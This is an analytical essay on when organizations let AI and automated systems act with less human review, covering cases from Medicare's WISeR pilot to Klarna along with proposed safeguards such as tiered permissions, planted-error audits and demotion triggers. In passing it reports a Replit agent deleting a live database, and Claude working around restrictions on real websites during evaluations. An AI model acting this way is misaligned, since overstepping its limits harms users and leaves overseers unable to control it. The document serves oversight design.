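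Managers were also encouraging engineers to use the tool. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* reported that the company had set a goal of 80% weekly use and tracked adoption closely. According to the same article, losing a spending tool in one region was far less serious than the 15-hour outage in October 2025, when a bug in Amazon's conventional automation software disrupted Alexa, Snapchat and Venmo.

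### Medicare's approval pilot

Traditional Medicare, the US government's health insurance for older and disabled people, rarely requires doctors to ask permission before treating a patient. On January 1, 2026, the agency that runs it, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), began a six-year pilot called WISeR in six states. For 13 services, including steroid injections for back pain, doctors must now either get approval in advance or have the claim reviewed before payment. Technology companies do the reviews with the help of AI.

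CMS had reason to act because Medicare's spending on skin substitutes, one of the services, had risen nearly 700% in two years, according to KFF Health News' *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (2026).

The change in authority is unusual. Regional contractors used to decide these claims, and reviewers examined fewer than 1% of Medicare claims by hand. GAO, Congress's auditor, concluded in *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026) that WISeR "effectively transfers decision-making authority" to the technology companies, because the contractors must follow their decisions. CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* says that the agency wants automatic approvals wherever possible but that a clinician must review every denial. Requiring human confirmation only for denials is sensible in principle, since a wrong approval wastes money but a wrong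 denial can leave someone in pain.

*AI is now deciding who gets healthcare in 6 US states* (BBC Science Focus, August 2026) reports that Keith Magnuson, an 83-year-old in Seattle with a painful spinal condition, was denied an injection three times and came to believe that software had made the decision. Jeremy Friese, chief executive of Humata Health, which handles requests in Oklahoma, said that its AI "can only be used to say yes" and that a nurse or doctor reviews any request it doesn't approve.

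A patient and a company could both describe the same process this way if clinicians sign whatever the software has not approved. It is unclear how often that happens. PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States* reports that in Texas, about 62% of requests are approved at first submission and 84% after physician review. If the physicians account for the whole increase, they approved 22 of every 38 requests that were not approved at first, so they were not simply signing denials.

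Doctors elsewhere described reviews that did not match their files. James Webb, an Oklahoma radiologist, recorded four times that a patient had no numbness, but received a denial that cited numbness. An Arizona doctor requested a neck injection and received a denial that referred to the middle of the back. Some doctors suspect that AI made these errors, but a hurried person can also misread a file, and Friese told KFF Health News he had not heard of AI fabrications. In either case, a clinician was supposed to catch the error before the denial went out.

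KFF Health News reported that Humata's software immediately approves 88% of requests where the clinical data support approval, while BBC Science Focus described 88%, Humata's main statistic, as the tool's accuracy. The figure KFF Health News reported covers only requests that deserve approval. It doesn't measure how many undeserving requests the software approves, or how carefully people review the remaining 12%.

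The evidence that CMS launched too early is stronger. About a month before the launch, Innovaccer, the company handling requests in Ohio, warned that its software was incomplete and not fully tested, and that it would have to approve every request automatically until the software was ready. CMS went ahead anyway. The records showing this became public through a lawsuit by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group. According to EFF, one request went unanswered for 83 days, although CMS says companies should respond within 72 hours. Two companies denied more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and one of them, Virtix, denied more than it approved.

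CMS noticed many of the problems quickly. Between January and March it sent warning letters to four of the six companies, Hanson reported in November in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*. New Jersey's reviewer had 459 cases waiting for a decision letter, and Arizona's had sent no letters. Hanson noted that the correspondence does not show that anyone lost medically necessary care. The delays may have little to do with AI, since a new approval system staffed entirely by people could have had the same backlog after six months of preparation.

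The way CMS pays the companies is more worrying. They receive a share of the money Medicare saves when a request doesn't lead to a paid claim. CMS withholds the payment if a patient wins on appeal, audits decisions, and can expel a company that is often wrong. But EFF found that poor quality scores cut payments by only 5–10%. Suppose a company earns $100 per denial and makes 1,000 correct denials. If a fifth of its wrongful denials are overturned on appeal, it keeps an average of $80 per wrongful denial. A 10% cut to all its payments would exceed its gain from 100 wrongful denials, but not from 200. Unless CMS expelled the company, the penalty would therefore deter a few wrongful denials better than many.

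In July, the Senate voted 46–50 against taking up a resolution to repeal WISeR. The pilot was still running in early December.

### Klarna brings people back

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, partly withdrew its automation without an accident or inquiry. In February 2024 it announced that an AI assistant had handled 2.3 million customer service chats, two-thirds of the total, in its first month. Average resolution time fell from 11 minutes to two, and the company said customer satisfaction had held steady.

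In May 2025, Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that the company had given too much weight to cost and that the result was "lower quality" (Fortune, 2025). Klarna began hiring people again so that customers could always reach a person. CX Today's *Klarna Grapples with AI-Led Customer Service* pointed out that this seemed to contradict the company's earlier figures.

Averages can hide a small share of bad chats, which may explain part of the contradiction. If 2% of 2.3 million chats go badly, 46,000 customers a month have a bad experience, but the average time and satisfaction score hardly change. People with a disputed payment or a stolen account would make up more of that 2% than people asking for a due date. Klarna published no figures on quality, so this is only a possible explanation.

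The demotion was also smaller than some headlines implied. CX Dive reported that the assistant still handled two-thirds of inquiries after the change, and Klarna said repeat problems had fallen by 25% since the assistant's launch. The company restored customers' access to a person and left routine work with the AI. This was fairly easy because customer service agents are much quicker to hire and train than triage nurses.

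### What the cases have in common

| System | Human step removed or weakened | Evidence at the time | How long until a stop or fix | What the organization restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiDAS | Staff investigation of each mismatch | Available by rechecking a few accusations | About two years | Staff checks |
| Robodebt | Officers' checks of payslips | Written legal doubts before launch | Over four years | Proof beyond averaging |
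| MCAS | Pilots' ability to stop it with the column | A slow response in a simulator | 22 months in service | Pilot control, with a second sensor |
| Replit agent | Approval before a deletion | None published | Days | Separate databases; narrower permissions |
| Kiro | Approval or peer review, on the reported account | None published | 13 hours | Peer review |
| WISeR | Human review of approvals | A vendor's warning about untested software | Still running | Warnings and correction plans |
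| Klarna | A person in two-thirds of chats | Averages for speed and satisfaction | 15 months | The option of a person |

In most of these cases, the organization had a clear measure of its expected gains but a poor measure of errors. Michigan and Australia could count the money they demanded, Klarna could measure the minutes per chat, and Amazon could count the engineers who used Kiro each week. Lemkin's experiment is an exception because it was one person trying out a product.

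The delay seems to depend on who suffers the loss. Amazon and Lemkin lost something of their own and knew within hours. In Michigan and Australia, the people harmed were poor, scattered and already under suspicion, and the agencies recorded their losses as income. Seven cases are too few to establish a rule, and mistaken debts are also harder to notice than a missing database. But before promoting a system, an organization could ask whether it would suffer from the system's errors itself or only hear about them in complaints.

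Normalization of deviance explains only some of these cases. The FAA's decision to keep the MAX flying after one crash is close to an example of it, but Robodebt was arguably unlawful from its first day, so officials had no sound standard to drift away from.

### Warnings in hindsight

Inquiries nearly always find that someone gave a warning, but knowing the outcome distorts readers' judgement of whether the organization should have foreseen it. In a 1975 experiment, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff described a little-known nineteenth-century war to people. Those who learned how it ended rated that ending as more likely than others did, even when he asked them to answer as if they did not know.

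Inquiries also rarely examine the warnings that proved wrong, which was the difficulty with John Hawley's warning about Patriot. Suppose organizations make 1,000 promotions and 50 fail, and that someone objects beforehand to 90% of the failures and, because most big changes have critics, to half of the successes.

| | Someone objected | Nobody objected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed | 45 | 5 | 50 |
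| Worked | 475 | 475 | 950 |
| Total | 520 | 480 | 1,000 |

Of the 520 promotions that drew an objection, 45 failed, or about 9%. Investigators who studied only the 50 failures would find an objection in 45 of them and might wrongly conclude that objections are almost infallible. An objection would still justify a closer look, though not a veto, because promotions without one failed only 1% of the time.

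A warning deserves more weight if the people in charge could have checked it at the time without predicting anything. Robodebt's officials have the weakest defence by that standard, because they could have asked an independent lawyer in 2015 whether averaging was lawful. Innovaccer's message to CMS was nearly as clear, since the company was describing the state of its own software. Boeing's slow simulator run is more ambiguous, because it was one pilot's response among the thousands of test results that an aircraft programme produces. It should still have prompted more tests, as a second Boeing employee involved in the sessions recommended.

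### Nobody knows how many promotions there were

No complete list exists of the times an organization let software act with less review, so the failure rate is unknown. These seven cases could have come from 70 promotions, a failure rate of one in ten, or from 70,000, a rate of one in 10,000. They therefore cannot show that promotion is usually a mistake.

Like the military and utility cases, these are a biased sample. Michigan's errors became known because claimants, lawyers and reporters pursued them, and a similar system that overcharged people by $30 each might never attract a lawsuit. A bank whose software approves small refunds without trouble also has no reason to tell anyone. The published record could therefore make promotion look more dangerous or safer than it is.

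These cases cannot show that removing the human step caused the failures, because they were selected for having a missing or weak human step. To learn what the step contributed, investigators need similar cases that kept it. Michigan's review comes closest to that comparison, and it suggests that staff involvement reduced false accusations by about half but still left far too many.

WISeR could provide much better evidence, because six companies are applying Medicare's coverage rules with different software and clinicians. Friese told Think Global Health that CMS tracks request volumes and denial rates across the programme, and the company that handles Texas also referred questions about data to the agency. If CMS published those figures for each company and had independent doctors re-examine a random sample of approvals and denials, outsiders could compare the companies' error rates. They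 could also see how often the clinicians who must review every denial change the result.

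## Checks to require before autonomy expands

Michigan's unemployment agency could have discovered its false fraud accusations by rechecking ten of them, and Boeing could have redone its safety assessments when it made MCAS more powerful. Researchers, companies and professional bodies have proposed making steps like these a condition of promoting a system. The table lists ten such checks with failures they might have prevented or limited.

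| Check | A failure it answers | Tested or only proposed? |
|---|---|---|
| Permission for each task | Replit's agent had the power to delete a live database | In use at ExxonMobil; effect untested |
| Thresholds fixed in advance | Utah's first gate for Doctronic had no pass mark | Standard in clinical trials; in Utah's newer pilots |
| Evidence from outsiders | Hospitals adopted Epic's sepsis model before an independent test | Outside tests have exposed weak tools; few rules require them |
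| Measured reviewer attention | Anthropic's testers approved 86% of dangerous commands | Tested in experiments; only proposed as a condition of promotion |
| Staged exposure | MiDAS went straight to accusing people across the state | In use for robotaxis and prescriptions; effect untested |
| Limits on irreversible actions | Patriot crews had only seconds to abort a shot | In use for Google's cooling; only proposed for hospitals |
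| Automatic demotion | Robodebt continued for years after heavy criticism | In some of Utah's agreements; effect untested |
| Fresh qualification after a change | Boeing strengthened MCAS on the basis of old assessments | In use at Waymo; effect untested |
| People able to take over | Polish doctors may have lost skill after using AI | Routine drills in aviation; mostly proposed for AI |
| A named authorizer | Nobody clearly had the job of validating Epic's model | Required for US autonomous weapons; effect untested |

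"In use" means only that some organization applies the check. Comparing organizations that apply it with those that don't would provide much better evidence, but none of the proposals is based on such a comparison. Research is limited even in medicine, where many of the proposals come from. *Clinical AI agents* (Ardic, 2026) reviewed the evidence on such agents and found mostly technical tests, prototypes and conceptual frameworks, with little evaluation in routine care.

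### Permission for one task at a time

Liu and Liu propose that hospitals write an *automation scope of practice* for their AI systems, a document that records what a system may do and under what conditions. The term comes from the rules on which procedures a nurse or physician may perform.

*Enhancing Physician Resilience to Generative AI* (Pan, Liu and Liu, 2026) turns this into a procedure. The hospital divides the work into tasks and assigns each a tier based on the clinical risk, how easily someone can check the output, how urgent the task is and how much it depends on a physician's judgement. The hospital then tightens the review if an error would be severe or hard to reverse, if the output is uncertain or conflicts with the clinician's own view, or if bias could distort the result.

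| Tier | What the AI may do | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Provide information or options only | Final diagnosis, chemotherapy dosing, withholding urgent care |
| 1 | Draft or summarize for a clinician to check | Clinical notes, medication histories |
| 2 | Suggest something a clinician must accept, change or reject | Possible diagnoses, warnings about drug interactions |
| 3 | Start set actions within fixed rules | Follow-up scheduling, sorting stable outpatient referrals |

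The triage tool's work spans two tiers, because putting a man with a sprained ankle in category 5 is much like sorting stable outpatients (tier 3), while putting a man with a heart attack there amounts to withholding urgent care (tier 0). Staff can't be sure on arrival which patient is which, so the hospital would have to limit the tool using facts that staff can record at the door. It might let the tool assign category 5 to adults with a limb injury, normal vital signs and no chest pain or breathlessness. Under Pan and colleagues' scheme, a task also moves to a stricter tier when the patient becomes unstable or data are missing, so if the blood-pressure monitor were broken, the patient would go to a nurse.

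ExxonMobil already assigns permissions this way. Besides the data engineering agent, Zheng and colleagues describe a system that helps engineers interpret about 20,000 oil-field reports a year. This system could carry out tasks under supervision, but the company only lets it advise because engineers have no independent record to check its conclusions against, and nobody can easily undo a wrong choice of equipment once it is down a well. The company lets the data agent act under supervision because staff can compare its repairs with the source data and reverse them. ExxonMobil could later give the oil-field system more autonomy on individual tasks if the company develops reliable automatic checks for them and the actions are reversible.

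The company has used risk questionnaires and trained advisers in its wider AI approval process for two years, so the approach is practical for a large firm. But Zheng and colleagues report no incident or error rates, and the paper cannot show that the two systems would have caused harm if they had been given more permission.

Software also needs to enforce written limits, since an instruction alone did not stop Replit's agent. Singapore's governance framework for AI agents tells developers to limit the tools each agent can use and to enforce those limits through authentication. An agent that only needs to read a database would then be unable to delete it.

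### Whether anyone could undo the mistake

A low error rate may not be enough to justify delegation if nobody can recover from the errors. *Governing Embodied AI in Clinical Care* (Liu and Liu, 2026) applies this argument to AI that moves patients or medical equipment. It treats competence as necessary, but limits the system's authority according to the hospital's ability to recover from a plausible failure. Staff must be able to detect the failure, interrupt it, and reverse or treat the harm, and the harm must have a limit. In the paper's example, if a system that repositions patients fails these criteria, the hospital must restrict it, redesign it or refuse permission.

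A hospital can sometimes make a decision more recoverable without changing the AI or how often it makes errors. If the triage tool wrongly puts a patient in category 5, a nurse can correct the entry in seconds, but only after noticing the mistake. If a nurse rechecked the vital signs of everyone in the waiting room every 30 minutes, a patient who was getting worse would wait at most half an hour for someone to notice, instead of four hours.

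A strict limit on irreversible actions can itself cause irreversible harm if the system has to wait. Neither a Patriot launch nor the impact of a ballistic missile can be undone. Liu and Liu's framework is still a proposal that needs empirical testing, including on cases like this. An organization could compare the worst plausible result of acting with the worst plausible result of waiting for a person. Waiting an hour to delete a database usually does little harm, while waiting a minute to intercept a missile may lead to deaths.

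### Who sets the standard and who supplies the evidence

*A Futures Framework for Clinical AI Governance* says existing frameworks do not clearly define how human oversight should change as autonomy grows, and calls for autonomy thresholds and escalation rules. *Clinical Artificial Intelligence Agents in Nephrology* proposes separate thresholds for each task to determine whether an agent may act, must ask a clinician to confirm, or must escalate.

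The organization should write down its thresholds and how it will measure them before it sees any results, to avoid the ambiguity of Doctronic's two agreement rates. A useful plan for the triage tool would specify the number of patients, the pass mark, which errors are serious enough to fail the tool outright, and who decides which category was correct. The IDx-DR researchers did much of this before their trial.

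The American Medical Association (AMA) has also moved towards evidence-based conditions. The AMA says its delegates adopted a policy in June 2026 that AI should be an assistive tool, "not an autonomous decision-maker". Its October framework nevertheless sets conditions for agents that take on clinical functions. *AMA releases governance framework for agentic AI in healthcare* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that these agents must be supported by evidence and continue to perform well. The framework's four questions cover which tasks an agent may do, in which situations, and who is accountable.

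The two positions are compatible if physicians keep control of the important decisions. But a hospital could read the October framework as permission to delegate whatever it has evidence for. For promotion, the framework's most useful requirement is continued good performance, because a hospital would have to keep measuring it after the committee had voted. The framework is a professional body's position, and nobody has yet tested whether hospitals that follow it make better decisions.

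The evidence for promoting a system should come from someone who does not gain from the promotion. *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now* (2026), an interview study of 20 developers, implementers and users of healthcare agents, found that commercial promises exceeded what the systems did in practice, and that evaluations favoured technical benchmarks over the safety of the whole working arrangement. Twenty interviews cannot establish how common these problems are. The University of Michigan's test of Epic's sepsis model shows what an outside evaluation can reveal.

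The customer can be as biased as the vendor, as when the agency that runs Medicare launched WISeR despite a vendor's warning. An outside evaluator for the triage tool would therefore need to be independent of the hospital managers who expect to save money on nurses. The evaluator could keep a set of patient cases that the vendor has never seen, test the tool on them, and report the results directly to the person who authorizes its promotion.

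A safety case brings the evidence together. According to *Artificial intelligence in health care*, writing one helps expose unstated assumptions. Liu and Liu's version, the *autonomy safety case*, links each permission to evidence from the place where the system will work and to the remaining risks. For example, the hospital might claim that the triage tool can safely file adults with limb injuries during the day. While writing the case, it might notice that it had assumed a nurse is always in the waiting room, which is untrue at shift changes.

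### A promotion rule in symbols

*The Digital Apprentice* gives one of the most explicit rules for moving an agent up a level. It looks at each skill separately and divides the agent's outputs into batches of equal size. For the latest batch, Wₜ, the correction rate ρ(Wₜ) is the share of outputs that a person had to correct. For every promotion beyond the entry level, the rule is:

promote if ρ(Wₜ) < ρ(Wₜ₋₃) and ρ(Wₜ) ≤ τ and S(Wₜ) ≥ p and H = 1

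The correction rate must be lower than it was three batches earlier and no higher than a set limit, τ. If the organization has a validated way to score quality, the share of outputs that reach an acceptable score, S, must be at least p. Otherwise, the organization drops that condition. H equals 1 only if a person has recorded an authorization.

Demotion is easier:

demote if ρ(W) > d or u > u_max

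The agent automatically loses a level if its correction rate exceeds a limit, d, or if it becomes too uncertain because the cases differ from those it has handled before. To regain the level, it must meet all the promotion conditions again, and a person must reauthorize it.

Suppose the hospital uses batches of 1,000 patients and sets τ at 3%. Nurses correct 6% of the tool's categories in the first batch, then 5%, 4% and 3%. The fourth batch meets both conditions on corrections, so the committee may promote the tool if the quality scores are also good enough.

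A tool that needed no corrections in either batch would fail the requirement for improvement, because its correction rate could not fall below zero. A tool with a steady underlying rate of 3% would pass it about half the time by luck. An organization could fix this by dropping the requirement once the rate has stayed below the limit for several batches.

The rule is untested. The paper's small demonstration examined how to measure and restore quality, using 40 to 60 prompts for each arrangement and an AI model as the judge. When the topic of the requests changed, the average score fell only from 0.957 to 0.930 out of 1, but the score for giving a clear next step was 0.770. Changing how the system produced its answers raised that score to 0.905. This result is a good reason not to base a promotion on an average alone, but it does not show that the promotion conditions select safe agents.

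### What a low correction rate can hide

The biggest weakness of the rule is its reliance on corrections. If reviewers change only outputs that are wrong, then:

correction rate = error rate × catch rate

Suppose nurses correct 3% of the triage tool's categories. The tool's error rate could be 3% or higher, depending on how many errors the nurses catch.

| | Nurses catch 90% | Nurses catch 20% |
|---|---|---|
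| Correction rate | 3% | 3% |
| Tool's error rate | 3.3% | 15% |
| Wrong categories left after review | 0.3% | 12% |
| Wrong categories if the hospital removes review | 3.3% | 15% |

Both tools have the same correction rate and would pass a 3% limit, but the second makes more than four times as many errors. Removing review raises the rate of wrong categories from 0.3% to 3.3% when nurses are attentive. When they are inattentive, it raises the rate by only a quarter, because they were preventing few of the errors. A hospital that saw little change after promotion might conclude that the tool was excellent, when its nurses had already been missing most of the errors before promotion.

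Tired reviewers can make the tool appear to improve. If the error rate stays at 5% while the catch rate falls from 90% to 20%, the correction rate drops from 4.5% to 1%, and the tool meets both of the rule's conditions on corrections. The demotion trigger would not help, since it also depends on people correcting errors. If a new head nurse later restored careful checking, corrections would rise back to 4.5% and might trigger a demotion. Staff could then wrongly conclude that the software had suddenly got worse.

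*The Digital Apprentice* acknowledges that a low correction rate may mean a reviewer has stopped checking, and recommends monitoring reviewers with occasional planted errors. But its formula doesn't account for reviewers' attention. The hospital could correct for this by requiring reviewers to catch a minimum share of the planted errors, or by dividing the correction rate by the share they catch and applying the limit to the result.

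Other proposals have a similar gap. Pan and colleagues recommend monitoring how often clinicians override the AI, but a falling override rate could reflect a better system or more tired clinicians. The American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA) describes "human-in-the-loop" as widely endorsed but poorly defined. Its proposed policies clarify responsibilities by separating the people who design a system from those who use it with patients and those who approve it. But a hospital could staff all three groups and still not know what share of errors its clinicians catch.

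### Planting errors to measure attention

To measure the catch rate, the hospital needs a known number of errors. It could plant 100 wrong categories among the 10,000 patients it sees in a month. For each one, a senior nurse would first assess the patient and record the right category, and the software would then show the reviewing nurse a wrong one. If the reviewing nurse corrected it, the hospital would count a catch. If the reviewing nurse approved it, the software would record a miss and file the senior nurse's category, so the planted error wouldn't affect the patient's place in the queue.

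Suppose the nurses catch 60 of the 100, a catch rate of 60% with a 95% confidence interval of about 50% to 70%. If they correct 3% of the tool's real categories, its error rate is probably about 5%, or between 4.3% and 6% across that interval. The hospital should also check some of the real corrections, because nurses sometimes change a category that was right.

The planted errors have to resemble the tool's real ones, so the hospital could draw them from mistakes the tool made in its silent trial. If a planted error puts a child with a severe allergic reaction in category 5, almost any nurse will notice, and the hospital will overestimate how many subtle errors its nurses catch. The errors should vary in difficulty, and the hospital should report results for the dangerous ones separately.

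The frequency of planted errors also affects the catch rate. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searching images for target objects missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only one in 100 did. If a hospital filled a shift with planted errors, its nurses would be unusually alert and would catch a larger share of them than they could on a normal day. With a 5% error rate, planting 100 more errors in 10,000 cases raises the share of wrong categories only to about 6%.

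Nurses should know that the hospital plants errors, but not when it does so. Secret tests could damage trust, and nurses who feared punishment might start changing correct categories to be safe. The hospital could reduce that risk by using the results to evaluate the review process, not to discipline nurses.

Planted errors have a better record than most of the other checks. Airport security agencies have long used software that inserts images of fake weapons into X-rays of real bags, and both Anthropic's study and the experiment on hidden software defects relied on planted problems. These examples show that an organization can measure reviewers' attention this way. No one yet knows whether hospitals would make better decisions about promoting AI systems as a result.

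### Starting small and going back

A hospital can limit the damage from a bad promotion by applying it to a few patients first. Suppose the hospital believes the tool's error rate is 3.3%, but it is actually 15%. If the tool files 5% of the month's 10,000 patients, it will put 75 in the wrong category, compared with 1,500 if it files everyone. A nurse who reassessed each of the 500 patients soon after the tool filed them would expect about 17 errors over the month, not 75, and would see the problem within days.

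Small stages cannot reveal problems that arise only at scale, such as the backlog of requests from Waymo's cars during San Francisco's power cut. The hospital would need to test for those separately, for example by simulating what happens if the tool sends 40 patients to the nurses at once.

Each stage also needs a way back. For the triage tool, the hospital could return all filing to nurses whenever any of these happened:

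- the tool puts a patient with a heart attack in category 4 or 5
- errors in a weekly sample exceed a set limit
- the vendor changes the model or the hospital changes a setting
- vital signs stop reaching the software
- too few nurses are on duty to recheck the waiting room

Liu and Liu likewise propose that hospitals withhold, downgrade or suspend an AI system's actions when the conditions behind its permission fail.

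Triggers based on error rates need large samples. Suppose the tool has a steady error rate of 3%, and the hospital demotes it whenever a weekly sample of 100 patients contains more than four errors. The tool would exceed that limit by chance in about 18% of weeks, and staff would probably learn to ignore the trigger or ask for its removal. With a sample of 1,000 and a limit of 40 errors, it would exceed the limit by chance in only about 3% of weeks. The hospital can reasonably stop using the tool after a single severe error, however, and investigate before it knows the rate.

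In October 2026, Anthropic demoted its own AI systems by suspending live internet access for all its internal evaluations. It reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use, in most cases by working around a restriction instead of stopping. The company considered the impact minimal, but it did not wait for a serious injury or try to work out which evaluations were safe enough to continue. However, people made the decision after an investigation, so the case offers little evidence about automatic triggers. A company can also interrupt its own tests much more easily than a hospital can interrupt triage.

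The system should qualify again after a demotion or any change that could affect its performance. How much testing it needs can depend on the change. Replaying old cases may be enough if a vendor corrects a spelling mistake on the screen, but the hospital needs a new silent trial if the vendor replaces the underlying model. Zheng and colleagues point out that a group of agents can have abilities that none of them has alone, so replacing one agent may mean reassessing the whole group. The hospital's contract should require the vendor to announce such changes, since staff may not be able to detect them.

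Even an unchanged system can become unsuitable for a particular patient. *Recoverability-Centered Trajectory Governance for Long-Horizon Clinical AI Agents* proposes safety cases for agents that manage a patient over time, with criteria for narrowing, renewing or ending their authority as the patient's condition changes. For example, a tool may be allowed to triage a woman with a sprained ankle by itself, but if she becomes short of breath an hour later, the reason for delegating her case no longer applies. The paper also proposes keeping a record of the agent's actions and unfinished tasks through software updates and handovers, so that the nurse who takes over knows what the tool has already done.

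### People who can take over and a person who signs

Automatic demotion can be dangerous if too few people are ready to take over the work. If the tool returns all 20 patients an hour to two nurses who can assess only 15, the queue grows by five every hour. The hospital therefore needs a plan for calling in a third nurse, even on a Saturday night, before it adopts an automatic trigger.

A hospital also needs nurses who can still assess patients without the tool's suggestions. Airline pilots regularly practise equipment failures in simulators, and a hospital could run a similar exercise with recorded cases. It could also switch the tool off for one well-staffed shift a month and compare the nurses' speed and accuracy with earlier results. If their performance declined, the hospital could add practice before promoting the tool further. The mixed evidence from colonoscopy does not establish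 how often nurses should practise.

Someone must also take responsibility for the promotion. Muoio (2026) reports in *Who’s responsible when clinical AI goes wrong?* that in late October the AMA followed its governance framework with another on who should answer for decisions, actions and failures involving AI. Pan and colleagues would divide responsibility according to what each party controls. Physicians would answer for their judgement in individual cases, hospitals for local testing and monitoring, and developers for the model's design and known limitations. When the triage tool files a patient on its own, no clinician has judged that case, so on this principle more of the responsibility falls on the hospital.

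Pan and colleagues propose that a committee approve each use, with members from clinical leadership, informatics, safety and law. A committee has more expertise than one person, but each member may assume that somebody else has read the evidence closely. The hospital could therefore have the committee examine the safety case and one named executive sign it. That executive should be able to refuse and, like the person Amazon holds responsible for an agent, should answer for what the tool does afterwards.

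A signature is weak protection if the document leaves out the bad news, as the Robodebt proposal to Cabinet did. The triage file should therefore include failed tests and written objections, and the outside evaluator should be able to add to it without the sponsor's approval.

### What the checks cost

These checks take time that hospitals could spend on patients. Pan and colleagues warn of disrupted workflows, alert fatigue and differences in hospitals' resources, and Liu and Liu want the burden of their own proposals measured by independent evaluators.

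These checks take very different amounts of staff time. If a senior nurse needs eight minutes to assess each planted error in the triage example, 100 of them take about 13 hours a month. Having nurses assess all 10,000 patients takes 1,333 hours, so measuring their attention adds about 1% to the work. If two physicians on an outside panel each spend ten minutes on each of 1,000 patient records, they need about 333 hours in total, and the hospital may have to repeat the exercise after a major update.

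A small hospital might reasonably share that expense with other hospitals that use the same tool, then run a shorter test on its own patients. It could also skip most of the checks for low-risk systems. For example, appointment-reminder software needs a way to stop a runaway batch of messages, but it probably doesn't need review by a panel of physicians.

### Benefits lost by waiting

Delaying a promotion can also harm patients it would have helped. Autonomous eye tests, for instance, reached many young people with diabetes who would not have gone to a specialist. Whether a hospital should wait depends partly on how quickly it would notice a mistake.

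Suppose the hospital thinks there is an 80% chance that letting the tool file patients without a nurse would prevent 100 wrong categories a month, and a 20% chance that it would add 200. A one-month silent trial would show which is true. If the hospital waits for the result and promotes the tool only if it reduces errors, it can expect to prevent 880 errors over a year (an 80% chance of preventing 100 a month for the remaining 11 months).

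If the hospital promotes the tool immediately, the expected benefit from a good tool is 960 errors prevented, minus 40 (20% of 200) for each month it would take to discover a bad one. Promoting immediately is better than waiting only if the hospital would notice a bad tool within two months. If discovery would take six months, the expected benefit falls to 720. Michigan's agency took about two years to put staff back into its fraud decisions.

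This calculation assumes that all errors are equally harmful and that the trial gives a clear answer, so a real hospital would have to adjust it. But it explains why the same delay can be sensible for triage and wasteful for data-centre cooling, where operators see within minutes if a room is too warm. It also shows that detecting errors faster can shorten the wait.

A hospital can promote a tool for some patients and not others. Under the kind of split that Jia and colleagues propose, letting the tool file only sprained-ankle cases would save some of the nurses' time now, while the hospital continued to gather evidence on patients with chest pain.

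### Gaming the thresholds

Once an AI system's promotion depends on a metric, people have an incentive to improve the metric instead of the system. Suppose a tool assesses 1,000 patients and is wrong on 20% of the 100 difficult cases and 1% of the 900 easy ones. Its overall error rate is 2.9%. If it sends all the difficult cases to a nurse, its error rate on the rest is 1%.

Sending those cases to a nurse is good design if the tool keeps doing so after its promotion, but the vendor is gaming the test if it loosens the setting once the tool has passed. The hospital can prevent this by freezing the settings during the test, reporting how many cases the tool escalated, and requalifying the tool after any later change.

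Managers who want the AI system promoted might also influence the result by discouraging nurses from correcting small errors, or by planting only obvious errors to produce a high catch rate. The outside evaluator should therefore choose the planted errors. Keeping some test cases secret would also help, but the hospital should publish the standard so that others can judge whether it was strict enough.

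### When the checks wear out

The committee that approves promotions can become less strict over time, just as reviewers do. It may examine the first application for three hours and the tenth for five minutes. If it grants an exception to a tool that narrowly misses the limit, the next vendor may ask for the same treatment. NASA also became less strict over time, despite its detailed reviews.

One partial remedy is to give every permission an expiry date. If nobody renews it, the triage tool returns to case-by-case approval, so neglect leads to more review. A guide from China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance similarly recommends reviewing agents' permissions periodically. Renewal could also become a formality, so the committee should compare each year's results with the original standard rather than with last year's exceptions.

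The hospital could also test the committee the way it tests its nurses. Once or twice a year, the outside evaluator could submit a realistic application with a serious flaw, such as an error rate calculated after nurses had corrected the tool's output. If the committee approved it, the evaluator would withdraw it before anything changed, and the hospital would have reason to recheck the committee's other recent approvals.
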